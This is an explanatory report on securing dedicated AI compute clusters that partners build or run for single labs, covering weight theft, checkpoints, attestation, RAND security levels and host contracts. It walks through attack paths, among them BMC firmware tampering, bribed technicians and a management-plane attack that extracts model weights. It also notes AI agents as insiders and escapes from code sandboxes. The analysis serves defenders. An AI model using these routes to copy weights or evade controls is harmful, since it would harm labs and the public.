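# Security of AI Clusters Built by a Partner for a Single Lab

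## Model weights, the clusters that hold them and the attackers considered

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, train and run many of those models on dedicated clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips that each serve only one lab. Another company often builds, owns or operates the cluster. For example, Microsoft built supercomputers for OpenAI, Amazon's Project Rainier serves Anthropic, and several companies share the work at the Stargate data centers that OpenAI uses.

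A host is any outside company whose staff or systems a cluster depends on. A host may own the land or building (the landlord), construct it (the builder) or run the computers (the operator), and one company can fill all three roles. The lab's most valuable files are therefore stored on machines that other companies' employees can start, update and repair.

### Weights and checkpoints

A trained model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices that labs kept mainly in data centers, though some copies were still on researchers' own machines.

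A model's size in storage is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Two trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at one byte each, or 4 terabytes at two bytes each. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a model of about this size published by the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which is about 4.5 bits, or just over half a byte, per parameter.

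The compression matters for security because a thief can compress the weights too. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of weight theft by the research organization RAND (2024), supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It advises defenders to assume that a thief needs only four bits of each weight, and perhaps only a quarter of the weights in models that divide their work among specialized parts. It recommends treating a model's "effective" size as at least ten times smaller than its size in memory.

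Limiting how fast data can leave a cluster can make large model weights much slower to steal. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries 2 terabytes in under half an hour. At 400 kilobytes per hour, a cap that RAND offered as an example, the same transfer would take more than 500 years.

RAND focused on weights because they contain the result of nearly everything a lab spends on a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. The thief needs only the hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Thiergart pointed out that the thief can also remove the safety training.

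A lab can gather its model weights in a few guarded places, which helps the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 study, contrasts weights with a lab's research ideas, which spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Training makes the weights harder to protect because it repeatedly saves copies of them in snapshots called checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains the weights at that point in training and usually the training software's working figures, so it can be several times larger than the finished model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, reports that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Frequent checkpoints let the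 run resume without starting over. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the final model. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes of attack.

### The cluster, from the fence to the chip

From outside, a cluster is a guarded site with a large electricity supply. One or more buildings stand inside the fence, along with power and cooling equipment that has its own control computers. The halls contain rows of racks, which are tall cabinets full of servers. A typical AI server has ordinary processors, memory and disks, plus several accelerators, which are chips made for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

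No single accelerator has enough memory to hold the weights of the largest models, so software splits them across many accelerators. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect accelerators within a rack, and another network, often InfiniBand, connects the racks. A cluster can contain tens of thousands of accelerators, and partial results cross these links continually during training. Guo and Tomlinson add that Microsoft connects separate data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train a model together. Some of the cluster's internal traffic therefore travels outside the physical perimeter of any data center.

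Storage systems hold the training data, the checkpoints and the finished weights. Two kinds of machine connect to outside networks. Gateways receive users' requests and return answers, and transfer nodes move data in and out in bulk. An operator can cap the outflow of data at these machines.

The management plane consists of the systems that start, configure, update and repair all these machines. It is separate from the lab's own workload, and the people who control it have access that ordinary users of the cluster lack. Two of its components are especially important for the security of weights.

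- **The hypervisor** is a program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines and controls which memory each may use. It runs beneath the customer's operating system. Unless the hardware prevents it, a hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine above it. Some operators leave it out and give the customer the whole physical server, an arrangement called bare metal.
- **The baseboard management controller**, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server's main circuit board. Administrators use it to monitor the server, switch it off and on, and troubleshoot it from a distance. It has its own network connection and works independently of the server's operating system.

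According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC can change startup settings, install firmware (the low-level software inside components) and control how the server boots. An attacker who controls the BMC can therefore tamper with a server before any of the lab's software starts, and running on bare metal does not prevent this. Researchers have found BMC flaws that leak passwords or give an outsider full remote access. Malicious firmware is hard to remove because it can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk.

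### Weights in storage, in transfer and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can read it. It protects stored weights well, because someone who steals a disk without the key can't read the weights on it. RAND recommends 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a dedicated key management system, for all but the lowest level of protection. Encryption also protects weights in transfer. The sending machine encrypts them, so an eavesdropper on the cable sees only scrambled data.

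Weights are hardest to protect while they are in use. To answer a question, an accelerator multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the user's text, and ordinary chips can do this only with unencrypted values. Techniques for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size. The server therefore decrypts the weights and loads them into high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the accelerator, which reads them from there to produce each new token, or piece of a word. The decrypted weights stay in that memory for as long as the model is running, which can be weeks.

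Confidential computing is the main attempt to close this gap. The hardware sets aside a protected area that the operating system, the hypervisor and the operator's administrators cannot read, and the weights are decrypted only inside it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this is important, though in 2024 they considered the GPU versions immature. Confidential computing also gives weaker protection against people with physical access to the machine.

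### Keys and attestation

If a lab encrypts its model weights, it has to hide only a 32-byte key from the host instead of terabytes of weights. But the server needs that key to run the model. If the key system releases the key to any software the operator starts, encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk but not from a dishonest administrator.

Attestation addresses this. It lets the lab check what a distant machine is running before it hands over any secret, and it works in four steps:

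1. **Measure.** As the machine starts, a trusted hardware component computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs. Changing even one character of the software gives a different fingerprint.
2. **Sign.** The hardware puts the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. The report includes a random number that the lab has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
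3. **Verify.** The lab's checking service confirms, using the chip maker's certificates, that the signature comes from genuine hardware. It then compares the fingerprints with a list of software that the lab has approved.
4. **Release the key.** If everything matches, the key system sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area of that machine can open. If anything differs, the key stays where it is.

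To protect the weights, RAND specified that the approved code should decrypt the model, run it and output only the model's response, never the weights or the key. Approved code can still contain bugs, which attestation does not detect because it only confirms which code is running. The lab must also trust the chip maker. Attestation gives little protection against a host that runs the verification service or decides which software is approved.

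### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much security a lab needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. It also sorted attackers by their people, time and money into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), each with a matching security level (SL).

| Attacker category | Scale of one operation | Matching security level |
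|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
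| OC4: standard operations of leading state-level attackers | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: likely thwarts most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations |

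The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has the protections of SL1 to SL3. RAND expected SL4 to "likely" work, but claimed only that SL5 plausibly would. It also wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The insider is placed at OC3 with criminal gangs because stopping either takes a similar investment. RAND described this person as someone "within the organization", so whether a host's technician counts as an insider is open to dispute. Because insiders are placed at OC3, SL2 offers no assurance against them, though RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3. She co-leads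 a group that works on SL5 and based the estimate on her dealings with the labs, none of which had published its level.

The scale is rough, and RAND did not intend it as a certification standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The dollar figures may also be out of date, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in 2026. Guo and Tomlinson observe that AI now makes attacks cheaper and speeds up the use of newly found flaws, so $10,000 may buy a more dangerous operation than it did in 2024.

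### Theft, sabotage and outage

RAND's security levels measure only protection against theft. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the lab may never notice the theft, and it cannot take the copy back.

Sabotage means altering the model, its training data or the machines to make the model perform worse or behave in ways the lab did not intend. Thiergart warned of covert sabotage that gradually lowers performance and wastes a lab's resources. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers disturbed GPU memory and badly reduced a model's accuracy. They also describe faulty chips that give wrong answers without an error message, and a lab could easily mistake deliberate damage for such a fault.

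An attacker can stop the cluster from working by flooding it with requests or by attacking its power or cooling. The lab will notice such an outage quickly.

Which of these dangers a host can cause depends on what it controls. A landlord who controls only the cooling can shut a cluster down but has no direct way to read the weights. An operator with full control of the management plane could cause all three. A defense against one danger can also make another worse. For example, spare copies of the weights at a second site help a lab recover from an outage but give a thief another place to steal them from.

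## What exclusive use of a cluster does and does not secure

A lab has exclusive use of a cluster when no other customer's programs run on its machines. Cloud companies call this single tenancy. It leaves four other questions open:

- Ownership: who has legal title to the land, the buildings and the chips?
- Physical possession: whose staff can walk up to a server and open it?
- Operation: who controls the management plane?
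- Key control: who decides when a machine receives the keys that decrypt the weights?

Ownership and physical access can belong to different parties. For example, an investment fund may own a building that none of its employees enter, while a technician with no ownership stake can remove a disk.

Even when a customer has exclusive use of a cluster's hardware, the operator's power over it can range from almost none to nearly complete. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes three forms of single-tenant cluster that the company, a US cloud provider, rents out. In the bare-metal form, Lambda's staff have no standing access to the software, but the customer can grant them temporary access. In the co-managed form, they keep narrow access that the customer can revoke. In the fully managed form, only Lambda administers the servers, and the customer works through Kubernetes, a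 program that distributes jobs among them.

### Five clusters compared

| Cluster | Exclusive use | Ownership | Physical possession | Operation | Key control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure supercomputer for OpenAI | Yes | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Not public |
| Project Rainier | Yes, at the Indiana campus | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Not public |
| Stargate Abilene | Yes, in the buildings that serve OpenAI | Crusoe and its investors (buildings), Oracle (computers) | Crusoe and Oracle | Oracle | Not public |
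| SpaceX's Colossus | Colossus 1: yes, for Anthropic. Colossus 2: no | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX; Anthropic's share of the administration is not public | Not public |
| Building leased by a lab (Anthropic Direct) | Yes | Landlords (buildings), leasing companies (chips) | The partner that manages the site | A partner runs the site; who administers the computers is not public | Not public |

A lab may have exclusive use of only part of a named project. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* reports that nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in New Carlisle, Indiana, all train or run Anthropic's model, Claude. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, while SpaceX's own lab, xAI, would keep running on Colossus 2. But a statement by Anthropic on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state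 investor, lists capacity at both sites, so the two labs apparently share Colossus 2.

A lab that leases a building may also own little of what is inside. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan to depend less on cloud providers that compete with it. Partners find the land and power for these sites and manage them. Anthropic leases the chips too, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which adds that the filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investors Macquarie and GIC are paying for a group of new buildings that Anthropic will rent.

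Exclusive use also lasts for a limited time, so others may use the machines before or after the lab does. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX rented out the cluster after struggling to connect it to its other data centers, so Anthropic was not its first user. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March 2027. A lab in this position needs to know what an earlier user left in the firmware and what will happen to its own disks when it leaves. Lambda promises to wipe every drive at the end of a contract and to destroy faulty ones.

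### Attacks that exclusive use removes or weakens

Most of the benefit comes from having no neighbors. Guo and Tomlinson describe several ways in which one customer of a shared data center can harm another:

- A customer can exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to break out of its own virtual machine and reach the memory of others on the same server.
- A program can work out another program's secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Security researchers call this a side-channel attack.
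- If the operator does not properly clear a GPU's memory between jobs, the next customer can read what remains, which could include pieces of the weights.
- An attacker can alter a model by accessing some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the rows beside them, a technique called Rowhammer.
- A customer can slow its neighbors down by taking up network capacity, or disrupt them by making its own machines draw too much power or give off too much heat.

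The first four attacks require the attacker's code to run on hardware that the lab also uses. Exclusive use therefore prevents other customers from carrying them out, as long as it covers the storage and network as well as the accelerators. Lambda claims to offer this, with no shared components inside the cluster's outer firewall. Exclusive use reduces the danger from power and heat but may not remove it, because other tenants can depend on the same building's electricity and cooling.

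Strangers can still reach a dedicated cluster through the lab's own products. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of Rainier's chips were doing inference, or running the finished model to answer users. Those users choose what text the machines process, and some also ask AI agents to write and run programs, usually in an isolated workspace called a sandbox. If the lab puts these sandboxes on the servers that hold its weights, a program that escapes from one is as dangerous as a hostile customer sharing the same hardware. Exclusive use also doesn't stop users from copying some of a model's abilities without access to the weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them.

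### Attacks that remain

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines the simplest possible arrangement, a training site with one tenant and one owner. Even there, the think tank found serious weaknesses that have nothing to do with other customers. Together with the threats in Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, they leave a long list:

- **The management plane.** The Foundation calls it a "blast radius multiplier", because an attacker who takes over one part of it may be able to spread through the whole cluster. It recommends giving this network the strictest protection on the site.
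- **Shared identity systems.** These check who is logging in and what that person may do. If an operator's administrators use the same accounts across its whole business, an attacker can steal a login in one place and use it in another. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, so a company-wide account there could give access to three labs' machines.
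- **Firmware.** An attacker can plant malicious firmware through the BMC, or simply by having full use of a bare-metal server before the lab gets it.
- **Suppliers.** A handful of companies make the key AI hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security from them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a policy institute, warns that AI data centers also depend on some parts made in China. Software is exposed too: in December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious package called torchtriton into PyTorch, a widely used tool for training models.
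- **People on site.** Technicians, guards and contractors can get near the machines regardless of who rents them.
- **The lab's own staff.** They already have permission to use the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, since agents act on their own with the access that people give them.
- **Links between sites.** Albergotti reported that Rainier is spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. An attacker can try to intercept or alter traffic on the long-distance lines that join such sites.

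A lab with a cluster to itself may be tempted to leave out some internal defenses. Lambda encrypts the data on its disks but by default does not encrypt traffic between the storage and the servers, because that traffic stays on the customer's own network. Someone who tapped this network could read a checkpoint as it passed, unless the lab had added its own encryption. Watching for intruders is also difficult. The Foundation points out that accelerators exchange so much data during training that ordinary inspection tools may not keep up, and that shutting machines down to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

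### One customer on a shared management plane

Providers and customers sometimes reason that a cluster is single-tenant and therefore isolated. A harder case tests this. Suppose a cloud company reserves a cluster for one lab but controls it with the same management systems that serve its public cloud. No stranger's program ever runs on the lab's servers. An attack could still go like this:

1. The attacker opens an ordinary account on the public cloud, or steals an administrator's login from an unrelated part of the company.
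2. The attacker uses that login, or a flaw in the management software, to issue commands as an administrator.
3. The attacker orders one of the lab's servers to restart with altered software.
4. The server asks for the decryption key as usual. If the key system sends it, the altered software can copy the weights.

Exclusive use does not prevent any of these steps, because the attacker never needs to share a machine with the lab. The cluster is isolated from other customers' workloads but not from whoever controls the management plane.

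Other barriers can stop the attack. Attestation would reveal the altered software at the fourth step if the lab controls the list of approved software. The operator can also build its servers so that no administrator command exposes a customer's memory, a design known as no operator access. If these barriers work, an attacker who controls the management plane can still switch the cluster off but cannot easily steal from it.

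Rainier may be a real example of the hard case. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, it runs as an "EC2 UltraCluster", and EC2 is the service through which Amazon rents computers to the public. The number of customers on Rainier's chips is therefore not enough to determine how isolated the chips are, and much depends on Nitro, Amazon's version of no operator access. The use of EC2 does not prove that the same management systems control both Rainier and the public service.

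A management plane built for one lab seems safer than a shared one if the operator can staff it equally well. It would not have to accept requests from the public, which removes one of the two entry points for the attack described above. But it would start with less scrutiny and probably a smaller staff. A large cloud company can afford a big security team for its shared management systems, and attackers have been testing those systems for years.

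Lambda's clusters have their own management networks behind their own firewalls. A lab that chose the fully managed form would still have to ask whether the accounts used to administer its servers also work on other customers' clusters. A lab that chose another form could cut off Lambda's access immediately, but this would not undo any changes made to the firmware before the handover or keep people out of the building.

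### A more valuable target that a lab can fortify

An attacker can easily find out where the largest dedicated clusters are. Converge Digest reports that the Indiana campus covers 1,200 acres, with 30 buildings planned. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells forecasts of data center capacity for named labs, which it makes building by building using satellite images. In a big shared cloud, by contrast, an intruder would first have to work out which machines held the weights.

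Knowing the destination helps with other attacks too. A tampered server ordered for a single-lab site will almost certainly be installed near that lab's models, whereas one sold to a general cloud company might end up serving any of its customers. A spy agency would also know which site's technicians to try to bribe.

Concentrating a lab's computing at one site matters more for sabotage and outages than for theft of the weights. A thief needs only one complete copy, from any site that has one. Forlini reports that Anthropic spreads its work over chips from several cloud providers, so a thief could ignore a well-known campus and try a weaker site that runs the same model. A successful attack meant to cause disruption, however, could affect a large share of a lab's computing if that computing is concentrated. Concentration also matters at training sites, which may hold unreleased models, training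 data and the lab's own methods in one place. The Foundation expects capable states to target them for this reason.

A lab with a site to itself can ask for protections that would be impractical in a shared one. Lambda offers a walled room or a steel-mesh cage around the machines, and lets the customer control the entry badges and assign the guards. Guo and Tomlinson suggest capping outgoing data at some high-security data centers. Such a cap suits training sites especially well because they don't send answers to the public. A public cloud operator could hardly impose the same limit on every customer.

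There is less evidence that labs have used this opportunity. Fluidstack (2025) announced that its sites for Anthropic in New York and Texas would be custom built, with a focus on "maximizing efficiency". SemiAnalysis found that Amazon's AI buildings follow the same blueprint as its ordinary cloud data centers from five years earlier, although a standard building can have unusual security inside. Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic rented it, so any changes to its layout would have had to fit around existing equipment.

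Any large dedicated site attracts more attention, but a lab gets extra protection only if it negotiates for it, preferably before construction starts. Otherwise, it gains little beyond not sharing the cluster with other customers. Accepting the attention in exchange for the protection is probably worthwhile against theft by a capable state, which has the time and money to find the weights in a shared cloud anyway. Labs also have no agreed security standard to write into these contracts. The Foundation found that the most widely used standards do not treat weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets, so each lab and operator has to improvise.

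## How one cloud partner and one lab divide security

A cloud provider usually secures the infrastructure, and the customer secures whatever it puts there. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, calls the provider's part security "of the cloud" and the customer's part security "in the cloud".

The division of security work depends on the service. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* covers a managed Kubernetes service. It makes the operator responsible for everything from the building up to the host operating system, the virtualization layer and the software that assigns jobs to machines, while the customer is responsible for its own applications. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* (2026) describes bare-metal clouds, where the customer also has to secure the operating system, the GPU drivers, its data and the model weights. Cisco sells security products to those customers, so it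 benefits from stressing how much work they take on.

The usual rule for dividing security is harder to apply to a dedicated cluster because the lab often helps to design it. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, has a contract with OpenAI for bare-metal machines, the *Master Services Agreement*. CoreWeave (2025) announced that an expanded deal would help train OpenAI's "most advanced next-generation models". The contract bars CoreWeave from changing the agreed technical specifications without OpenAI's written consent. It also allows for parts of CoreWeave's systems to follow OpenAI's own specifications. If one of those parts has a weakness, the usual rule does not settle which company should have caught it.

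OpenAI can ask for stricter security than the agreed standards, but the contract treats this as a request for a new feature, priced at cost plus a margin. The host's level of security therefore depends partly on what the lab will pay for.

### Who controls, sees and repairs each layer

On a bare-metal cluster, the host usually controls the lower layers and the lab controls the upper ones.

| Layer | Who normally controls it | Who can see a failure | Who can repair it |
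|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Host | Host, through guards, cameras and entry logs; the lab only if it has its own cameras or guards | Host |
| Power and cooling | Host | Host first; the lab when machines slow down or stop | Host |
| Firmware | Host until handover, then often both | Either may miss malicious firmware; attestation can reveal some changes | Host, using the manufacturer's fixes |
| Network | Host for cables and switches; often the lab for the outer firewall | Host for broken equipment; the lab for odd traffic from its own machines | Host for equipment; whoever runs the firewall for its rules |
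| Operating system | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Job scheduler | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Keys | Depends on the contract | Whoever keeps the log of key use | Whoever issues the keys, though new keys cannot undo a theft |
| Code | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Staff | Each company for its own | Mostly the employer | The employer, though the lab may be able to cut off a host employee's access |

The company that notices a failure often can't fix it. A lab's engineers may see that a server has dropped out of a training run, but the host's staff have to open the machine and replace the part. Responsibility for firmware is also split. Lambda delivers its servers with up-to-date firmware, but says it won't, and generally can't, update the network equipment afterward without the customer's approval. The host knows how to install an update but needs the customer's permission, so a known flaw can stay unpatched while one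 company waits for the other.

An attack that crosses the boundary between the two companies is harder to notice than one that stays on one side. Suppose a bribed technician restarts a server and tampers with its BMC, the computer used to administer it remotely. The partner's entry log shows an authorized visit, and the lab's log shows a restart, which looks routine in a cluster where hardware fails every day. Neither company has much reason to suspect an attack until someone compares the two logs.

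CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed that CoreWeave would lead in investigating and fixing incidents in its own systems, and that OpenAI would do the same in the environment it runs on them. OpenAI alone is responsible for securing that environment and its data, except where CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching the agreed security standards. Each company must also tell the other about incidents, and OpenAI has up to 72 hours to do so. A thief with a fast connection could copy a large model in under an hour, so a notice would be more useful for investigating the theft than for stopping it.

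The contract gives OpenAI some view of the layers it doesn't control. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break into them, as long as it hands over the results and takes reasonable care not to cause an incident. Interruptions from these tests don't count against CoreWeave's uptime. CoreWeave must also watch its systems and facilities for break-ins.

CoreWeave also promised not to access OpenAI's data unless a law or an official demand requires it, and then only after written notice. Meta got weaker terms. Its *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave lets CoreWeave access data "as necessary to provide the Services" and suspend the service at its own discretion for emergency maintenance or to protect its network. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only on grounds listed in their contract, such as legal orders, mutually agreed outages, and events beyond CoreWeave's control.

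OpenAI's stronger terms are still only promises about how CoreWeave will behave. CoreWeave's staff do the hands-on repairs to the servers and the network, so they can physically reach machines whose data the contract forbids them to read, and only technical barriers can stop a technician who is willing to break the rules.

### How Lambda's boundary moves

Lambda publishes a matrix that assigns the security work for each of its three types of cluster. All three use dedicated hardware, so they differ only in who manages it.

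| Layer | Self-managed (bare metal) | Co-managed | Fully managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and guards | Lambda arranges them | Same | Same |
| Outer firewall | Customer runs it | Lambda proposes changes, customer approves | Tied into the rules of the Kubernetes system that Lambda maintains |
| Server administration | Customer; Lambda has no standing access | Lambda has narrow access that the customer can revoke | Lambda only |
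| Operating system | Customer updates and secures it | Both, during agreed maintenance periods | Lambda updates it |
| Stored data | Encrypted; customer controls access | Same, with help from Lambda if the customer approves | Same |
| Monitoring | Customer's own tools | Shared procedures, with a log of Lambda's actions | Logging built into the cluster |
| Support | Lambda repairs hardware on request | Lambda also maintains the system to an agreed plan | Lambda manages Kubernetes and the cluster throughout its life |

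Every lab depends on Lambda and its data center providers for the physical security of the building, even if it manages everything else itself. Lambda limits entry to its own employees and to providers' staff with a specific need, although local authorities may enter the hall where local codes require it. A lab can pay for a cage that it controls, but it has to ask early because Lambda builds the cage before installing the hardware.

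The row for stored data overstates the customer's control. Lambda lists the customer as controlling access to its data in all three forms, but in the fully managed form, only Lambda administers the servers, and the customer can't log in to them directly. Disk encryption doesn't keep Lambda out, because those servers decrypt the data. Lambda acknowledges elsewhere in the same document that customers who choose this form give it access to the cluster.

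Lambda's system creates a unique storage key for each cluster when Lambda builds it, before the customer takes over. A lab that wants to keep its weights from Lambda should encrypt them itself, with a key that Lambda has never held.

A self-managed cluster gives the lab the most control but isn't always the safest choice, because the lab has to update the operating system, collect the logs and notice intruders itself. Cisco warns that attackers can use an out-of-date GPU driver to keep a foothold. A frontier lab can probably afford the staff for this work. A smaller lab may be safer with a co-managed cluster, since it can still shut Lambda out and gets a record of everything Lambda does.

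### Microsoft's clusters for OpenAI

In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer with about 10,000 GPUs in Azure, its cloud. It had built the machine with OpenAI, for OpenAI's use alone. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, that the two companies had "built all these supercomputers together".

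Microsoft also gets to use the designs. In the same interview, Nadella said that Microsoft has access to OpenAI's innovations "even at the system level", and that it plans to build them for OpenAI first and then use them more widely. This further blurs the usual rule, because Microsoft's engineers will know a great deal about the hardware OpenAI relies on, and a flaw in an OpenAI design could reach machines that serve Azure's other customers.

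Microsoft's newest large AI sites, called Fairwater, are less exclusive than the 2020 machine. The first two are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* lists OpenAI and Microsoft's AI group and Copilot assistant among the users of its AI data centers. TechInformed reports that the network joining the Fairwater sites carries work for OpenAI, Copilot and Microsoft's "superintelligence" team.

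The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site has the computing power of 769,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. It estimates the Wisconsin site's at 446,000 H100s, rising to about 4.5 million by mid-2028. It considers OpenAI and Microsoft the likely users of both sites. Microsoft owns the Atlanta chips but is a tenant in a building that another company, QTS, built, so even this partnership involves a third party.

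Nadella gave a business reason for the mixture. He didn't want Microsoft to be "a hoster for one company", and he wanted capacity that could switch between customers and between training and serving models. That flexibility somewhat weakens security. OpenAI may still have whole halls or buildings to itself, but a host is less likely to accept strict limits on a site, such as a low cap on outgoing data, if its own products need the same site.

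### The links between Fairwater sites

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the Fairwater data centers as directly connected. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the two campuses roughly 700 miles apart. According to Converge Digest, the connecting network has more than 120,000 miles of fiber, some of which Microsoft repurposed.

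Nadella told Patel that a single training job can run across the sites. There are two main ways to divide such a job:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of machines a copy of the model and a different share of the training data. The groups regularly exchange the adjustments that each has calculated, so that their copies stay the same. If the groups are at different sites, each site has a full set of weights.
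- **Model parallelism** splits the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of the weights and passes its partial results to the next. A site with only part of the model would be less useful to a thief. But this method exchanges data much more often, which makes it harder to use over long distances.

Nadella mentioned both methods but didn't explain how Microsoft divides a job between Georgia and Wisconsin. Microsoft probably uses data parallelism over that distance, which would let a thief target the less secure site.

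The speed of the links also rules out a low cap on data transfer between sites, one of the simplest defenses. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, told Patel that a neighboring Fairwater building would join a "one petabit network". If that means one petabit per second, the network could carry 2 terabytes, about the size of a large model, in 16 milliseconds. A low cap would defeat the link's purpose, so Microsoft has to treat the connected sites as one secure area and put the cap at its outer edge.

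Every connected site needs the same protection. Data Center Frontier reports that the network also reaches Azure AI supercomputers that Microsoft designed before Fairwater. An intruder might find one of those older sites easier to enter and use it to reach the newer ones, unless Microsoft has put strong internal barriers between them.

### What the two companies have disclosed

Microsoft's public statements about security at these sites are mostly general. On an April 2026 earnings call, Nadella told investors that millions of servers use the company's own networking, security and virtualization chips, including a system called Azure Boost (Microsoft, 2026). He was describing Microsoft's whole fleet and didn't explain what the chips prevent the company's administrators from doing. During the tour with Patel, Guthrie declined to say how many racks the Atlanta building holds, though Epoch AI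 estimates the site's capacity partly from satellite and drone images.

In 2024 OpenAI published an outline of its research systems, which ran on Azure. Several people had to approve access to stored weights, and the network blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. Azure's identity service checked who was logging in. OpenAI therefore set the rules for access but relied partly on Azure to enforce them.

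Much of the information needed to determine how Microsoft and OpenAI divide security at Fairwater is still not public, including who controls the keys and whether Microsoft's administrators can read the memory of a running server. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft offers bare-metal service for the most demanding training, but did not say whether OpenAI uses it at these sites. OpenAI's arrangement could fall anywhere between what Lambda calls self-managed and fully managed.

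### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft hosts OpenAI and also has a license to its models. In *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI*, Microsoft (2025) described its rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", in products such as Copilot. The companies have changed the terms twice since January 2025.

The first change came in October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2025) divided OpenAI's intellectual property in two:

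- **Models and products.** Microsoft has rights to these through 2032. They cover even models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work.
- **Research.** This means the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft's rights last until 2030, or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, if that comes first.

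Microsoft stated that it keeps its rights to model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, all of which it listed as outside the research category. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular use.

Microsoft placed models that OpenAI keeps for internal use in the research category but excluded weights from that category, so the wording leaves unclear how long Microsoft's rights to those models' weights last. Lockwood, a commentator on the deal, also found the distinction between the two categories unclear and asked whether Microsoft has rights to both on different terms. That seems the most natural reading. If it is right, Microsoft has had some claim even to models that OpenAI never released.

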